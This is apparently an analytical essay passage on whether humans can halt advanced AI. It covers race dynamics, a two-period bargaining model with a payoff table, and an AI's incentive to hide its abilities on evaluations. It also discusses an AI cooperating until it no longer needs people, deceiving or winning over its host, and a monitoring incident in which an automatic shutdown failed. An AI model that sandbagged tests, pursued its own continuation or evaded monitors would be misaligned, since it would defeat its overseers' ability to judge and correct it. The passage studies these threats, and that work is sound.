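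Rivalry can also lead a cautious host to believe that it has to stay ahead. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which the company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses market forces to spread them. thezvi objects that this also encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic could set an example from second place.

As machines took over production, producers would lose more by pausing. If producers doubled their output every year, one that paused for 11 days would end up about 2% behind its rivals. A six-week pause would leave it about 8% behind, and a year's pause would leave it with half their output. Binder expects governments to face the same pressure. A country that banned the robots would fall behind those that allowed them, and even an agreement between the United States and China would fail if they couldn't keep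 the technology out of every other country.

### Halting before the leverage expires

As discussed under the leverage condition, humans lose leverage over an AI as it becomes more independent. People who want to use the threat of a halt therefore have to do so before the AI can manage without humans.

Mohseni models this choice with two periods. After the first, people can halt the AI's development and keep the current arrangement. If they let it continue, they have to make a new bargain with a more capable and independent AI. They halt if they expect the new bargain to leave them worse off. The table illustrates this with people divided into the AI's owners and everyone else.

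| | Halt | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 50 | 270 |
| Owners | 5 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 45 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 300 |

People as a whole have 50 if they halt and 30 if they continue, so they should halt, even though this gives up gains of 200. If the AI could make a binding promise to leave people with 60, both sides would do better by continuing, since the AI would still have 240. Mohseni proves that if the AI can make such promises, people never halt when some later division would have been better for both sides.

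Such a promise would be hard to enforce against an AI that may later be able to outthink the enforcer. Its terms would also reflect the balance of power when the two sides agreed to them. Mohseni therefore recommends building commitment devices while people can still halt the AI.

In one of Mohseni's examples, wasteful halts become more common when the AI cares moderately about people, because its care improves the present arrangement and gives people more to lose. The halts disappear only when the AI's care is close to the maximum.

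The table also shows a problem with relying on the host. The owners would gain 15 by continuing, while everyone else would lose 35. If the owners control the off-switch, they will leave the AI running. Mohseni treats people as one party in the two-period model, but the result about small elites suggests that such a split is likely. Voters and courts would have to make the owners halt, or at least make continuing less profitable.

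### Why a capable AI might hide its abilities

People also need to know when to halt. If they would stop any AI that they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to perform badly on tests. Let V be what the AI gains if people let it continue, and η the chance that an evaluation catches it hiding its abilities. In Mohseni's model, it hides them if the cost of doing so is less than

(1 − η)V.

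If V is 100 and η is 0.3, the AI will hide its abilities unless it must give up at least 70 to do so. If it must give up only 5, evaluators would have to catch it at least 95% of the time to remove the incentive.

Hiding abilities works only if people still trust a poor test result. Suppose letting a weak AI continue is worth 10 to them, and letting a highly capable one continue is worth −40 on average. If the evaluation catches 30% of the systems that hide (η = 0.3), people will let an AI continue after a poor result as long as they think no more than about 26% of AI systems are highly capable. Up to that level, every highly capable AI hides its abilities, and people learn little from a poor result. If their initial estimate was 26%, a poor result would lower it only to about 20% for that AI, because the evaluation misses the other 70% of systems that hide.

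An aligned AI would have the same incentive if it valued being allowed to continue. Finding that an AI has hidden its abilities therefore doesn't prove it is misaligned.

The incentive may be weaker in practice than in the model, where a halt leaves the AI with nothing. OpenAI slowed Astra's development but didn't abandon it. An AI has less reason to hide its abilities if revealing them would only delay it by a few weeks. Underperforming can also be risky, because companies might replace an AI that seemed weak.

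Mohseni recommends that the decision to halt not depend on capability alone. OpenAI's proposed standards start with a capability limit, but a company could go beyond it if it showed that its safeguards were adequate. For the first limit, OpenAI wants to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. This approach gives an AI less reason to hide its abilities than an automatic halt would, if the AI expects to pass.

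Measuring capability would be difficult too. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. InfoCom reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores.

An AI could cooperate openly, instead of hiding its abilities, and wait until it no longer needed people. A patient AI would lose little by waiting, but the firm or government hosting it might replace it first. If the chance of replacement were 20% a year, the AI would have about an 11% chance of lasting ten years. It might therefore try to influence its successors' goals, or win over its host while it still depended on people.

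### A host that is deceived or takes the AI's side

A host can't use its power against a danger it doesn't know about. An AI planning a takeover might behave well in every test and avoid the kind of incident that led OpenAI to pause. Planned Obsolescence notes that it could also manipulate people into building the infrastructure it needed to survive without them, possibly in secret.

Even a host that notices the danger may react slowly. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about another two and a half hours. An automatic shutdown should have stopped it but failed, which confused the staff. The model was only trying to identify someone from a blog, but a more dangerous one might have used that time to copy itself elsewhere.

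OpenAI has since tightened its controls. It said in November that it keeps frontier training off the live internet and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. Exame notes that the research systems still have the connections they need to operate, and that OpenAI accepts that future models may find new gaps. OpenAI has also found that more capable models are harder to monitor.

Outside evaluators could help a host that was being deceived. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo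 can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Resisters could use such reports to warn people inside and outside the company.

A host that knowingly sides with the AI is a different problem, because better evidence may not change its mind. The AI might be making its owners rich or giving its government a military advantage. The law could then work against people trying to shut the AI down, with police protecting its data centres.

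Such a host could still lose its political will. Its staff could leave, its customers could go elsewhere, and perhaps its elite could split, as Portugal's did over its colonies. Resisters would then be in the kind of conflict Mack described, at least while the host could still restrain the AI.

Automation could also remove that opportunity. Binder argues that governments have answered to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers funded by oil revenue can often ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position. A government with automated factories and weapons would lose little if its citizens stopped working or refused to fight. The AI might still need that government's protection, but the public would have much less power to make the government withdraw it.
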